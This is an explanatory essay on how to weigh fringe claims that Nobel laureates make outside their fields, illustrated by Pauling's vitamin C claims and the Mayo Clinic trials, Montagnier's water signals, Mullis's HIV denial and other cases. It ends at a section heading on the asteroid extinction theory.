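# How to judge fringe scientific claims from Nobel laureates outside their field

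## What does a Nobel Prize certify, and what makes a claim fringe?

Winners of the Nobel Prizes in the sciences are among the few researchers whose names the general public knows, and some of them have defended ideas in subjects far from the work that won them the prize. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) opens *Epistemic Trespassing* with the chemist Linus Pauling, who held that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers who tested the idea disagreed. A reader usually cannot settle such a dispute by looking at the evidence, because the studies are technical, each side cites some, and telling a sound study from a weak one takes training the reader lacks. The reader can see only that a famous scientist disagrees with the specialists. How much the scientist's fame should count depends first on what a Nobel committee has checked.

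### What the prizes reward

Alfred Nobel's 1895 will set up prizes for particular achievements. The physics prize was to go to whoever made "the most important discovery or invention", as quoted by Live Science, and the medicine prize to whoever made "the most important discovery", according to The National (2022). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences picks the winners in physics and chemistry, and the Nobel Assembly at the Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, picks those in medicine. Each award carries a short and usually narrow citation. The 2026 physics prize went to Francis Halzen for "decisive contributions to the IceCube Neutrino Observatory" and for the discovery of high-energy neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, from deep space (*The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026*, 2026). The medicine prize went to Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel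 for work on light-sensitive ion channels and on optogenetics, the technique of controlling cells with such channels (*The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*, 2026).

Nobel's will specified benefits conferred "during the preceding year", but in practice the wait is much longer. Halzen sketched a way to catch neutrinos in Antarctic ice in 1988, and the resulting observatory first detected high-energy neutrinos in 2013 (Fattaruso, 2026, *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The 2026 chemistry prize went to Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai for reactions that favour one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. The Academy's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) dates Kagan's decisive step to 1986 and Soai's to 1995 and 2003. Peyton Rous, the oldest medicine laureate, was 87 when he received the 1966 prize for chicken-tumour experiments published in 1911.

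The prize is trustworthy largely because of this delay. By the time a committee acts, other laboratories have usually had years to repeat the work, build on it or find mistakes in it. The 2013 physics citation, for the theory of how subatomic particles get their mass, refers to the experiments at the CERN laboratory that had recently confirmed it. So a Nobel Prize is very strong evidence that the cited discovery is real, and good evidence that the laureate was highly skilled in that line of work at the time.

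A Nobel Prize is much weaker evidence for a laureate's other ideas, even those in the same science, than for the work it honors. *All Nobel Prizes in Physics* (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2026) reproduces Albert Einstein's 1921 citation, which singles out the law of the photoelectric effect (how light knocks electrons out of metal) and does not mention relativity. Gustaf Dalén won the 1912 prize for automatic regulators used in lighthouses and buoys, which gives no reason to think the committee examined his views on atomic theory.

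The Nobel committees reward a scientist's best result and do not count the failures. A researcher who published one great discovery and nine bad conjectures is as eligible as one who was right ten times out of ten, and in some sciences a taste for improbable ideas may well raise the chance of a great discovery. The committees do not try to measure general judgement, meaning how often someone is right across many questions and how readily they give up an idea that has failed.

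The lack of a Nobel Prize also doesn't mean that specialists who disagree with a laureate are less able. The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow at most three people to share an award, and some sciences, including geology and most of psychology, have no Nobel Prize of their own.

Only 664 people have won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine. Through 2025, individuals had received 230 awards in physics, 200 in chemistry (*All Nobel Prizes in Chemistry*) and 232 in medicine (*All Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine*). The six laureates of 2026 bring the total to 668 awards, but four people won twice: John Bardeen in physics, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless in chemistry, and Marie Curie once in each. A list of a dozen laureates with strange ideas therefore covers just under 2% of all laureates in these fields.

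The category of a Nobel Prize can give the wrong idea of a winner's expertise. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, won the 2002 prize in economic sciences, an award that Sweden's central bank founded in 1968 in Nobel's memory. The prize recognised research, much of it done with Amos Tversky, on how people judge probabilities and make choices under uncertainty, and on what economists could learn from it. A newspaper that quoted Kahneman on interest rates as "a Nobel-winning economist" would have misstated his expertise. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the two winners of the 2024 physics prize, is a computer scientist, and the prize citation concerns machine learning with artificial neural networks. The citation is a better guide to a laureate's expertise than the category, and the laureate's published work is better than either, since most scientists know a good deal more than the one thing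 that made them famous.

### Fields, experts and outside claims

Ballantyne proposes another way to mark the limits of competence, starting from questions. A set of questions defines a *field*, along with the evidence and skills needed to answer them. A field in this sense can be far narrower than a university department. How proteins fold is one field and how well a drug works in patients is another, though a biochemist may have colleagues who work on each. An *expert* is someone with enough of the field's evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer its questions reliably.

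On this account, expertise is limited to a particular field and time. A laureate who made a discovery in 1986 and then stopped reading the literature may no longer be an expert even on the subject of the prize. Ballantyne also separates the ability to reach true beliefs from the social standing that credentials give, so expertise does not depend on credentials such as a Nobel Prize. Experts can also be wrong. Ballantyne gives the example of Isaac Newton, who was an expert on the physics of his day but held many mistaken views, because the evidence then available could mislead even a flawless reasoner.

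An *outside claim* is a claim that an expert makes about a question in a field where they are not an expert. The boundary can be unclear, because some questions need evidence from several fields. Ballantyne's example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The physicist Luis Alvarez, who helped propose that an asteroid impact was the cause, was an outsider to some of those fields but brought relevant skills. It therefore helps to ask which part of a claim lies outside the speaker's competence, and whether the argument depends on that part.

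A *fringe claim* is one that nearly all experts in the relevant field reject or consider very improbable. An outside claim need not be fringe. A chemist who warns that smoking causes lung cancer is making an outside claim, but every oncologist would accept it. Insiders can also make fringe claims, as the astronomer Fred Hoyle did when he went on defending a universe without a beginning long after almost all other cosmologists had given the idea up. The hard cases are claims that are both outside and fringe, where a laureate without expertise in a field contradicts nearly all of its experts.

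Under this definition, a view that a quarter of the specialists hold is a minority view rather than a fringe one, and a claim so new that no specialist has looked at it is untested. The definition's weakness is that it depends on who counts as an expert. Nearly all homeopaths believe in homeopathy, so if they were the relevant experts, their doctrine would not be fringe. It helps to choose the experts by the question the claim raises. Whether a remedy cures a disease is a question about clinical evidence, so the relevant experts are the people who can design and interpret clinical trials, whatever they think of homeopathy.

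### Four things that often get run together

It takes different evidence to show that a claim is false, that it is fringe, that it is pseudoscience, or that its author is a crank. People tend to mix up these charges when they argue about famous scientists with odd opinions.

Whether a claim is fringe depends on what experts think at the time, so its status can change in either direction while its truth stays the same. After the First World War, doctors and dentists widely accepted that hidden infections in the teeth and tonsils caused disease all over the body, and millions of people lost teeth because of this belief. The supporting studies turned out to have basic flaws, and by the late 1950s the theory was on the fringe. It had been just as wrong in 1920, when it was respectable. Fringe status is evidence that a claim is false, often strong evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim by itself.

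*Pseudoscience* is the practice of presenting an activity as science although it does not work as science does, for instance because its followers explain away every failed prediction. Philosophers and scientists still dispute exactly where the border between science and pseudoscience lies. An astrologer may correctly forecast a recession, but the method is still worthless. A careful researcher who uses ordinary scientific methods to support a fringe claim and publishes the data is not engaged in pseudoscience, even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

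A *crank* is someone who keeps promoting a claim without merit and does not respond to refutation. Calling someone a crank is therefore a judgement about their conduct over time as well as about the claim. Someone who proposes a wild idea and drops it after it fails a fair test was wrong, but is not a crank. So a reader could be quite sure that a laureate's claim is false and still have no grounds for calling the laureate a crank.

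### Weighing a piece of evidence

"How much should the fame count?" is a question about evidence, and probability theory has a standard way of putting it. Bayes's rule, in what mathematicians call its odds form, is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 20 means odds of 1 to 19. The *prior odds* are the odds before considering the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The *posterior odds* are the odds after taking that evidence into account.

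Suppose that 1 in 20 cars of a certain model has a failing alternator. A warning light comes on in 90% of the cars with the fault and 10% of the cars without it. The light is on in your car. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. Counting cars gives the same answer. Among 200 cars, 10 have the fault and 9 of those show the light, while 19 of the 190 without the fault also show it, so 9 of the 28 cars with the light on have the fault.

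Many people expect a figure nearer 90% because they consider how often the light catches a real fault but forget how rare the fault is. A high detection rate is also uninformative on its own. If the light came on in 90% of sound cars as well, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the driver would learn nothing. A second light multiplies the odds again only if it adds new information, which it would not if both lights used the same sensor.

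For a laureate's fringe claim, the prior odds come from the *base rate*, the share of claims of that kind that turn out to be true. The evidence is the laureate's assertion of the claim. Its strength depends on the ratio between how likely the laureate would be to assert the claim if it were true and how likely if it were false. We can't infer this ratio from the laureate's brilliance. If a brilliant person defends exciting ideas about equally often whether they are true or not, the ratio is close to 1, and their assertion barely changes the odds.

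### Did the laureate say it?

All of this applies only if the laureate made the claim, and some claims are falsely attributed. In April 2020, social media posts said that Tasuku Honjo, a Japanese immunologist who shared the 2018 medicine prize, had declared the COVID-19 virus man-made. According to AAP FactCheck's *Nobel Prize-winning professor did not say coronavirus was manufactured in China*, one Facebook post claimed Honjo had said that the virus did not come from bats and that "China manufactured it". The post also argued that a natural virus would harm only countries with the same temperature as China. A spokesperson for Kyoto University, where Honjo works, told AAP FactCheck that he had said none of this.

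The story was circulating by 22 April, and the British businessman Lord Sugar was among those who shared it. In *A Nobel Prize-winning immunologist has not said coronavirus is manmade, as claimed*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reviewed Honjo's interviews and public statements from the preceding days and found no suggestion in them that the virus was unnatural. On 27 April the university published *Statement from Tasuku Honjo on COVID-19* (2020), in which Honjo objected to the use of his name "to spread false accusations and misinformation". The claim had also appeared on a Twitter account in Honjo's name, which Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site, identified as fake.

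The posts falsely claimed that Honjo had worked for four years in a laboratory in Wuhan, the city where doctors first identified the disease. Full Fact found no mention of such a job in his official biography. Honjo is an immunologist, so his opinion on where a virus came from would have been at least partly outside his field. The invented job made him appear to have both relevant expertise and first-hand knowledge.

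Readers of those posts saw only a report that a laureate had made the claim. People who invent quotations will do so whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, so under Bayes's rule an unsourced report has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however eminent the laureate. Checking the attribution is easier than judging the science. Readers can look for the laureate's own paper, a recording or a signed statement and compare the wording, since press reports easily turn a remark that something "cannot be ruled out" into an assertion. Sometimes the attribution is correct. Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 medicine prize for the discovery of HIV, did argue in public that the coronavirus was man-made.

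## Which laureates' outside claims failed, and how?

Researchers have tested Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C more thoroughly than any other laureate's outside claims. They ran dozens of trials on colds and three randomised trials on cancer, and Pauling answered the cancer trials point by point. We can therefore distinguish his wrong claims from his unproven ones.

### Vitamin C and colds

Pauling won the 1954 chemistry prize for work on the chemical bond and the 1962 Peace Prize for campaigning against nuclear weapons. *Nobelists Gone Wild*, a survey by Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues of laureates with odd beliefs, traces his interest in vitamins to 1941, when doctors diagnosed him with a kidney disease. He went on a low-protein, salt-free diet, took vitamin supplements, and got better. He credited the supplements, but because he had changed his diet at the same time, he couldn't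 know whether they had helped.

Pauling also argued that everyone has, in effect, an inherited vitamin C deficiency, because most mammals make their own and humans can't. Collins and Pinch, in their account of the dispute in *Dr. Golem* (2005), trace this idea to his earlier and much admired work showing that sickle-cell anaemia is a molecular disease. The premise is true, but it doesn't settle the dose. A few tens of milligrams a day prevent scurvy, and only trials can show whether thousands do anything more.

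Pauling later recalled praising vitamin C in public before he had read the trials. A professor wrote to ask him for a single double-blind study showing that it beat a placebo. (In a double-blind study, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real treatment.) After some months Pauling checked the literature and found six. In 1970 he published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* and claimed that 1,000 mg a day would reduce the incidence of colds by 45%.

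Linus Pauling's advocacy of vitamin C prompted more than two dozen new trials. Cochrane's *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* pools the placebo-controlled trials up to late 2012. Among 10,708 people in the general population, those who took at least 200 mg a day were 3% less likely to catch a cold than those on placebo (risk ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.00), and the true reduction may be zero. The vitamin did halve the risk in five trials with 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises. Daily use also shortened colds by 14% in children and 8% in adults, which is about half a day of a week-long cold. People who started the vitamin only after symptoms appeared got no consistent benefit.

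Pauling was wrong that vitamin C prevents colds in ordinary people, and partly right that it shortens them. In their Cochrane review, Hemilä and Chalker (2013) found no useful effect on how many colds people catch. Their finding is more convincing because they are hardly hostile to vitamin C. Hemilä complains on his website that Cochrane rejected their 2016 update for reasons unrelated to its scientific validity.

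### Cameron's hundred patients

The cancer claim started with Ewan Cameron, a surgeon at the Vale of Leven Hospital in Scotland. Cameron thought tumours spread by releasing an enzyme that breaks down the jelly between cells, and that vitamin C might help the body make an inhibitor of that enzyme. In 1971 he wrote to Pauling about the first dying patients he had given large doses of the vitamin.

In one later case, a 45-year-old truck driver with a cancer of the lymph tissue received vitamin C during a delay before his radiotherapy and was well within two weeks. He stopped taking it, relapsed, started again and recovered again. This is stronger evidence than most anecdotes because recovery followed treatment twice. But he was one patient out of many, and cancers occasionally shrink on their own.

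*Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer* (Cameron and Pauling, 1976) provided the main evidence. It compared 100 terminal patients who had received vitamin C (ascorbate) with 1,000 controls who had not, ten for each patient, chosen from the hospital's records. The treated patients usually received 10 g a day by drip for about ten days and by mouth after that. In the manuscript, they lived an average of 204 days after doctors had judged them untreatable, and the controls 50 days. Sixteen per cent of the treated patients lived for more than a year, against 0.3% of the controls.

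Cameron and Pauling's manuscript describes controls of the same sex as the treated patients, with the same kind of cancer and, apart from some marked exceptions, within five years of the same age. This contradicts Lilienfeld and colleagues, who write that the controls weren't matched for age. The comparison was flawed because Cameron and Pauling did not match for how far the cancer had advanced or how well the patients still were. They also did not assign patients to the vitamin at random, and wrote only that they believed the treated group to be a random selection.

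The study also measured survival from different starting points in the two groups. For treated patients, it counted from the start of vitamin C, after at least two doctors had agreed that ordinary treatment had nothing more to offer. For the controls, a doctor named Frances Meuli searched old files for the date when an operation showed the tumour to be inoperable, doctors gave up treatment, or the patient was admitted for the last time for terminal care. A patient whose count begins at the final admission has little time left. Meuli didn't know how long the treated patients had lived, which kept her from favouring short-lived controls, but the starting dates still differed.

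This kind of bias can produce the whole result. Suppose two patients with the same cancer both die 300 days after diagnosis, but doctors call the first untreatable on day 100 and the second on day 250. Counted from those dates, the first survives for 200 days and the second for 50, a fourfold difference that no treatment caused.

William DeWys of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) found signs that this had happened. If the groups were comparable, the time from diagnosis to the "untreatable" label should have been about the same in both, but it was shorter in the vitamin C group, as the oncologist Cabanillas (2010) explains in *Vitamin C and Cancer*. DeWys also found that more than 20% of the controls had died within a few days of being labelled untreatable, while none of Cameron's patients had, according to David Gorski, a surgeon who writes for the blog Science-Based Medicine.

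Cameron had a reasonable excuse for the design. In *Vitamin C and Cancer: A Personal Perspective*, he wrote that a lone surgeon in a smallish hospital would have needed a decade or more to collect enough similar patients for a randomised trial. Pauling had been asking the NCI to run one since 1973, and its officials kept refusing. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* (2022), a defence of the vitamin's advocates, rightly emphasises this. But the data were weak, and Cameron and Pauling should have drawn a weaker conclusion. They instead announced "strong evidence" that the vitamin tripled survival for most patients and multiplied it by at least 22 for about 7% of them.

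Other favourable reports had similar problems. *Prolongation of survival times of terminal cancer patients*, from Japan, includes a hospital where patients on high doses of vitamin C lived 115 days on average and controls 48, but only six patients received the high doses. Cameron later compared some 1,800 incurable patients in three Scottish hospitals, this time counting survival from their first hospital visit. Median survival was 343 days with vitamin C and 180 without, so the advantage was now less than twofold. Even that may overstate the benefit, because patients who died quickly had less time to be offered vitamin C.

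### The Mayo Clinic trials and Pauling's replies

The NCI eventually persuaded Charles Moertel, a cancer specialist at the Mayo Clinic, to run a trial. Edward Creagan, Moertel and colleagues reported it in *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (1979). They randomly assigned 150 patients with advanced cancer to either 10 g of vitamin C a day or a similarly flavoured lactose placebo. They could evaluate 60 patients on the vitamin and 63 on the placebo, and found no appreciable difference in symptoms or survival.

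Pauling objected that most of these patients had already had chemotherapy. He said chemotherapy damages the immune system and that vitamin C works largely by strengthening it. He had raised the issue with Moertel in August 1978. The Linus Pauling Institute's *Linus Pauling Rebuts New Mayo Study on Vitamin C* (1979) quotes his letter, which told Moertel to enrol enough patients without prior chemotherapy, since otherwise "the trial cannot be described as repeating the work of Cameron". Creagan and colleagues also wrote, wrongly, that half of Cameron's patients had received chemotherapy, when the true figure was 4 in 100.

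Pauling's objection, which he had made in advance, implied that patients without chemotherapy would do better on vitamin C. Moertel's team tested that next, giving vitamin C or a placebo to 100 patients with advanced colorectal cancer who had never had chemotherapy. They published the results in January 1985. No tumour shrank measurably, the disease advanced as quickly with the vitamin as without it, and patients on placebo lived just as long. A third double-blind trial, by Tschetter and colleagues, had also found no benefit. Together the three trials involved 367 patients.

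After the second trial Pauling and Cameron produced more objections, which Collins and Pinch set out in detail. The first was that the Mayo doctors had stopped the vitamin as soon as a tumour grew, after a median of two and a half months, whereas Cameron's patients had taken it until they died. We can check this against the Scottish figures. Cameron and Pauling described survival with the formula

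fraction alive after *t* days = exp(−*at*),

where *a* is the daily death rate. They put *a* at 0.021 for the controls and about 0.007 for the treated patients over roughly the first 100 days. After 75 days, then, about 21% of the controls and 59% of the treated patients should still have been alive, so the benefit was supposed to begin early. The second group of Mayo patients was in better health, and fewer of them would have died that soon in any case. But their tumours should at least have grown more slowly while they took the vitamin, and they did not.

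Cameron also suspected, with some reason, that patients in the placebo group were taking vitamin C on their own. Moertel's team had checked the urine of only 11 patients, six of them on placebo. One of those six was excreting more than 550 mg of vitamin C a day, when a cancer patient normally excretes 10 mg or less. The team called the amounts in the other five "negligible", but by that it meant only that they were no higher than 550 mg. Such contamination shrinks the measured difference between the groups, though it would take a lot to hide a fourfold gain in survival.

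The third objection was a "rebound effect", in which suddenly stopping the vitamin makes tumours grow faster. The Mayo researchers did not think this effect existed, and Collins and Pinch consider the objection perhaps the weakest of the three.

Pauling's tone changed as well. In an April 1985 letter to the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published both Mayo papers, he called the second one "fraudulent" and said that continued silence would suggest the editor had joined a "conspiracy to suppress the truth" (quoted in Richards 1991). He had also treated a colleague harshly. In 1978 Arthur Robinson, the first president of Pauling's institute, told him that the recommended doses seemed to speed up skin cancers in mice. By Robinson's account, the institute then asked him to resign, killed his animals and impounded his data. Robinson sued, and the institute settled for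 $575,000. Gorski acknowledges that Robinson's account may be one side of a falling-out between old friends, though $425,000 of the settlement was for slander and libel.

In *A proposition* (Pauling and Moertel, 1986), a printed debate, Pauling defended a milder claim than before. He argued that vitamin C, added to conventional treatment, improved most patients' general health, increased survival "somewhat", and greatly helped a few. Collins and Pinch think the trials never refuted the idea that vitamin C controls cancer without curing it. They are right that trials of this size cannot exclude a small benefit for some patients, but the benefit Cameron and Pauling claimed in 1976 was not small.

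### Does it matter that the Mayo patients took pills?

The most common objection today is that the Mayo patients took their vitamin C by mouth, while Cameron's patients started on a drip. Collins and Pinch do not list this objection among Pauling's replies in 1985, and most of the support for it comes from later research. *Ascorbate as a Co-Factor for Fe- and 2-Oxoglutarate Dependent Dioxygenases* reports that infusions can raise the level in the blood about 100 times higher than oral doses can. *Pharmacological ascorbate as a novel therapeutic strategy to enhance cancer immunotherapy* describes how vitamin C at such concentrations generates hydrogen peroxide around a tumour, which can kill cancer cells and spare normal ones.

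The objection is correct that the Mayo trials provide no evidence about infusions, but it is a weaker defense of Cameron's results because his treatment was mainly oral. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* notes that patients received a drip only at the start, for up to ten days. Those infusions might conceivably have had a lasting effect, but differing start dates explain the same figures without one. Some of the Scottish patients may also have been short of vitamin C to begin with, which is one of the weaknesses listed in *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials*. Correcting a deficiency might make a dying patient feel better without affecting the cancer.

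No tumour responded in the first modern studies of vitamin C infusions that Cabanillas describes. Riordan and colleagues gave 24 terminal patients up to 50 g a day for as long as eight weeks, and Hoffer and colleagues gave 18 patients still larger doses. Both studies were small and had no control group. Randomised trials have since given mixed results. In 2022 doctors in China reported on 442 patients with metastatic colorectal cancer, half of whom had infusions as well as chemotherapy. The median time before the cancer progressed was 8.6 months with the vitamin and 8.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2024 a team at the University of Iowa reported that patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer lived a median of 16 months with infusions and chemotherapy, and 8.3 months with chemotherapy alone. The difference is striking, but the trial had only 34 patients, all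 of whom knew which treatment they were getting.

Two of Pauling's claims have clearly failed. He said that vitamin C nearly halves the number of colds, and that large doses, taken mainly by mouth, make dying cancer patients live several times longer. Robinson also remembered him saying that vitamin C alone could prevent and cure 75% of all cancer, a claim for which he had no experimental basis. Tests of his claim that it treats schizophrenia have had mixed, mostly negative results. It is still unknown whether vitamin C infusions help alongside chemotherapy in particular cancers. If they do, it will probably be because of the hydrogen peroxide they produce, whereas Pauling argued that vitamin C strengthens the body's own defences.

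### Luc Montagnier and the signals from diluted DNA

Montagnier was a virologist whose team at the Pasteur Institute isolated HIV in 1983. In 2009, a year after his Nobel Prize, he reported that DNA from certain bacteria and viruses gives off electromagnetic waves in water. He said the signal persisted even when he diluted the solution so far that no DNA was left. He published this in *Interdisciplinary Sciences: Computational Life Sciences*, a journal that, according to Lilienfeld and colleagues, he had founded and edited, and that accepted the paper in two days. That is hardly enough time for a referee to read such a claim carefully or ask for more experiments.

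Montagnier told an interviewer that he could detect a signal at a dilution of 10⁻¹⁸, or one part in a billion billion. If a millilitre of the original solution held a billion DNA molecules, a millilitre of the diluted liquid would have a one-in-a-billion chance of containing even one. The water would therefore have to preserve some trace of the DNA. But the bonds between water molecules break and re-form within trillionths of a second, and physicists know of no structure in pure water that lasts long enough to serve as a record.

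A faulty measurement is a much more likely explanation. Montagnier's apparatus was essentially a coil of wire connected to an amplifier and a computer, and a coil also picks up electrical noise from the building. To rule this out, someone else can code the tubes so that the person reading the signals doesn't know which ones ever held DNA. The French immunologist Jacques Benveniste made a similar claim about diluted antibodies in 1988, and his effect disappeared when investigators from the journal *Nature* had his laboratory repeat the work with coded tubes. Montagnier's signals have never passed a test like this in an independent laboratory.

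Montagnier extended the idea anyway. He blamed such waves for autism, Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis, and claimed that DNA could "teleport" from one test tube to another. According to Williamson's *The Nobel Prize-winning scientists who ruined their legacies by staying alive*, other laureates shook their heads when he presented the work at a meeting in 2010. British homeopaths were delighted, because their remedies are so dilute that many contain none of the original substance. He also came to believe that vaccines cause autism, which large controlled studies had already contradicted.

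Luc Montagnier's claims about COVID-19 were closer to his own field, but they also failed. He said that the coronavirus contained genetic material from HIV, but the matching stretches were so short that similar ones turn up by chance in many unrelated organisms. Whether the virus escaped from a laboratory is a separate question, and still disputed. He also said that vaccination was helping to produce new variants, but the Alpha and Beta variants had both appeared by the autumn of 2020, before any country began mass vaccination.

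### Kary Mullis and HIV

Mullis shared the 1993 chemistry prize for inventing the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying a small amount of DNA billions of times. He denied that HIV causes AIDS. In his 1998 autobiography, he argued that the virus is barely detectable in people with the disease, and he predicted that later generations would find the theory as silly as the persecution of Galileo. His doubts began when he couldn't find a paper that satisfied him to cite for the statement that HIV is the probable cause of AIDS. He said that even Montagnier couldn't show him good evidence.

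There was plenty of evidence that HIV causes AIDS, but it was spread over many studies. Some of the clearest came from British men with severe haemophilia, who needed injections of a clotting factor extracted from donated blood. Some batches carried HIV and some did not, so which men were infected was more or less an accident. Among those without HIV, about 8 in 1,000 died each year, as before the epidemic. Among those with HIV, the annual figure had risen to 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. Both groups had the same illness and the same treatment, so neither can explain the difference.

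Drugs designed to block HIV's enzymes also saved lives, which would not have happened if the virus were harmless. Doctors in the United States began prescribing them in effective combinations in 1996, and the death rate from HIV disease fell by almost half in a single year, before Mullis's book came out. As for the claim that the virus was hard to detect, laboratories were by then measuring its genetic material in patients' blood, often with PCR.

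Denial of this kind led to many deaths in South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and his government held back antiretroviral drugs in the early 2000s. Researchers at Harvard compared the number of people who got the drugs with the number the government could feasibly have treated. They estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and that about 35,000 babies were born with HIV infections that treatment could have prevented.

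Mullis's connection to this is weak. He wrote the foreword to a 1996 book by Peter Duesberg, the biologist who led the opposition to the HIV theory, and Duesberg later sat on a panel that Mbeki convened to debate the cause of AIDS. Mullis's name made the doubters look more respectable. But Mbeki and his ministers made the decisions, and they could have relied on Duesberg and others without Mullis, so it would be wrong to assign him any definite share of the deaths.

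### Autism, race, telepathy, climate and supplements

Nikolaas Tinbergen shared the 1973 medicine prize for studies of animal behaviour, and he discussed autism in his Nobel lecture. He thought it came largely from a failure of attachment between mother and child. He and his wife later recommended "holding therapy", in which a parent holds the child for long periods and tries to make eye contact, even if the child resists. In 1977 Susan Folstein and Michael Rutter published a study of 21 pairs of twins in which at least one twin was autistic. Both twins were autistic in 4 of the 11 identical pairs and in none of the 10 fraternal pairs, which suggests a genetic cause. The numbers were small, but later studies have supported the finding. The Tinbergens still published *Autistic Children: New Hope for a Cure* in the 1980s. Reviewers have found no good evidence that holding therapy works, and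 it has physically harmed some children.

William Shockley, who shared the 1956 physics prize for the transistor, argued that the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans was mainly genetic. He proposed paying people he considered genetically disadvantaged to be sterilised. He based his argument on the fact that IQ is partly heritable within a population, but that doesn't tell us why two populations differ. If a gardener sows the same mixed seed in rich soil and in poor soil, genes may explain much of the variation within each bed while the soil explains the whole difference between them. In 1961 the German psychologist Klaus Eyferth came close to testing the genetic claim directly. He compared the children of German mothers and Black American soldiers with those of German mothers and white American soldiers, and found almost the same average IQ in both groups. The soldiers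 were not a random sample, so the study isn't conclusive, but it is stronger evidence than any Shockley had.

Brian Josephson won a share of the 1973 physics prize for predicting how currents behave across a thin barrier between superconductors. In 2001 he wrote that quantum theory, combined with theories of information, might lead to an explanation of telepathy. But nobody has shown telepathy to occur in an experiment that others can reliably repeat, so he was trying to explain an effect that hasn't been established. Quantum theory also gives telepathy little support, because although measurements on two distant particles can be correlated, the theory implies that nobody can use the correlation to send a message. Josephson has also defended water memory and cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can take place at room temperature. He argued that the many failures to reproduce cold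 fusion weren't conclusive because effects in materials are sometimes hard to reproduce. They are, but one could use the same argument to dismiss any failed experiment.

Ivar Giaever, who shared the same physics prize as Josephson, called global warming "a non-problem". He said in a 2012 talk that he had looked into the subject for perhaps half a day on Google. He considered the Earth's average temperature amazingly stable because it had risen only from about 288 to 288.8 degrees above absolute zero in 150 years. Absolute zero is the wrong comparison because a small percentage change on that scale can mean a very different climate. During the last ice age, when ice covered most of Canada, the planet was about 6 degrees colder than before industrialisation, a difference of only 2% on Giaever's scale.

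John Clauser, who shared the 2022 physics prize for experiments on entangled particles of light, said in 2023 that he did not believe there was a climate crisis. He argues that clouds act as a thermostat and that climate scientists have neglected them. Clouds are among the most studied uncertainties in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, concluded in 2021 with high confidence that changes in clouds amplify warming overall.

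Louis Ignarro's case is different because he started from his own subject. He shared the 1998 medicine prize for showing that nitric oxide acts as a signal that widens blood vessels. A few years later he became a consultant to the dietary supplement company Herbalife and promoted Niteworks, a powder meant to increase the body's nitric oxide. In 2004 he and his colleagues reported that mice with high cholesterol developed less artery disease when given three of its ingredients, the amino acid arginine and vitamins C and E, and he told a reporter that "what's good for mice is good for humans."

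The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Ignarro, as a member of the academy, could submit it without the usual peer review. He didn't disclose his interest in Herbalife, and the journal later printed a correction about the conflict of interest. By 2012, Herbalife had paid him at least $15 million, according to Lilienfeld and colleagues. His claim about humans went beyond what he had shown, and there is almost no independent evidence that Niteworks works in people. In a 2006 trial, American doctors gave arginine or a placebo to 153 patients who had recently had a heart attack. They stopped the trial early after six patients on arginine and none on placebo had died. The patients were sicker than most Niteworks customers and didn't take the product, but the result shows how little one can assume about people from studies in mice.

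### What recurs

This section includes only cases that failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often laureates' outside claims fail. Some features recur, but none appears in every case.

Most of the claims rested on evidence that could not distinguish the proposed cause from others. Pauling recovered while changing his diet, Cameron's patients and controls had different starting dates, and Montagnier's coil could pick up stray signals. A better comparison was usually possible, and in several cases someone else made it. Mullis and the two climate sceptics instead offered little data of their own and dismissed a large literature they had not mastered.

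Several laureates could also publish in ways that other scientists couldn't. Pauling used his membership of the National Academy of Sciences to publish the 1976 comparison in the same journal that later published Ignarro's mouse paper. At the time, members could in effect choose their own reviewers. An ordinary referee might well have asked Cameron when each patient's survival time began. Membership didn't guarantee publication, since the journal had earlier broken its own rules to reject a theoretical paper by Pauling and Cameron. The editor of another journal, who advocated vitamin C, then accepted that paper without seeing it. Montagnier had his own journal, and Mullis wrote a popular book.

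Fewer of these cases involve money than one might expect. Ignarro is the only laureate among them whom a company clearly paid to promote its product. Pauling turned to supporters of alternative medicine after the usual government agencies refused him large grants, so changing his mind would have put that funding at risk. There is no sign that money influenced what Shockley or Josephson believed.

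Hardly any of these laureates gave up a claim after a negative test. Pauling spent years asking for a randomised trial, got two from the Mayo Clinic, and accepted neither. His first objection was a good one, because he had raised it before the trial and it gave Moertel something to test next. He raised the later ones after the results were in, and each was a reason to ignore them. He was just as stubborn about other people's discoveries, and attacked Dan Shechtman's work on quasicrystals, which later won a Nobel Prize, until his own death.

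## Which outsiders' claims proved right, and what set them apart?

Luis Alvarez, an American physicist, is the best example of a laureate who was right about another field. He won the 1968 physics prize for discoveries about subatomic particles. Twelve years later, he and three colleagues argued that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs and much other life at the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago. Most dinosaur specialists rejected the idea at first, but most researchers now accept it.

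### A centimetre of clay

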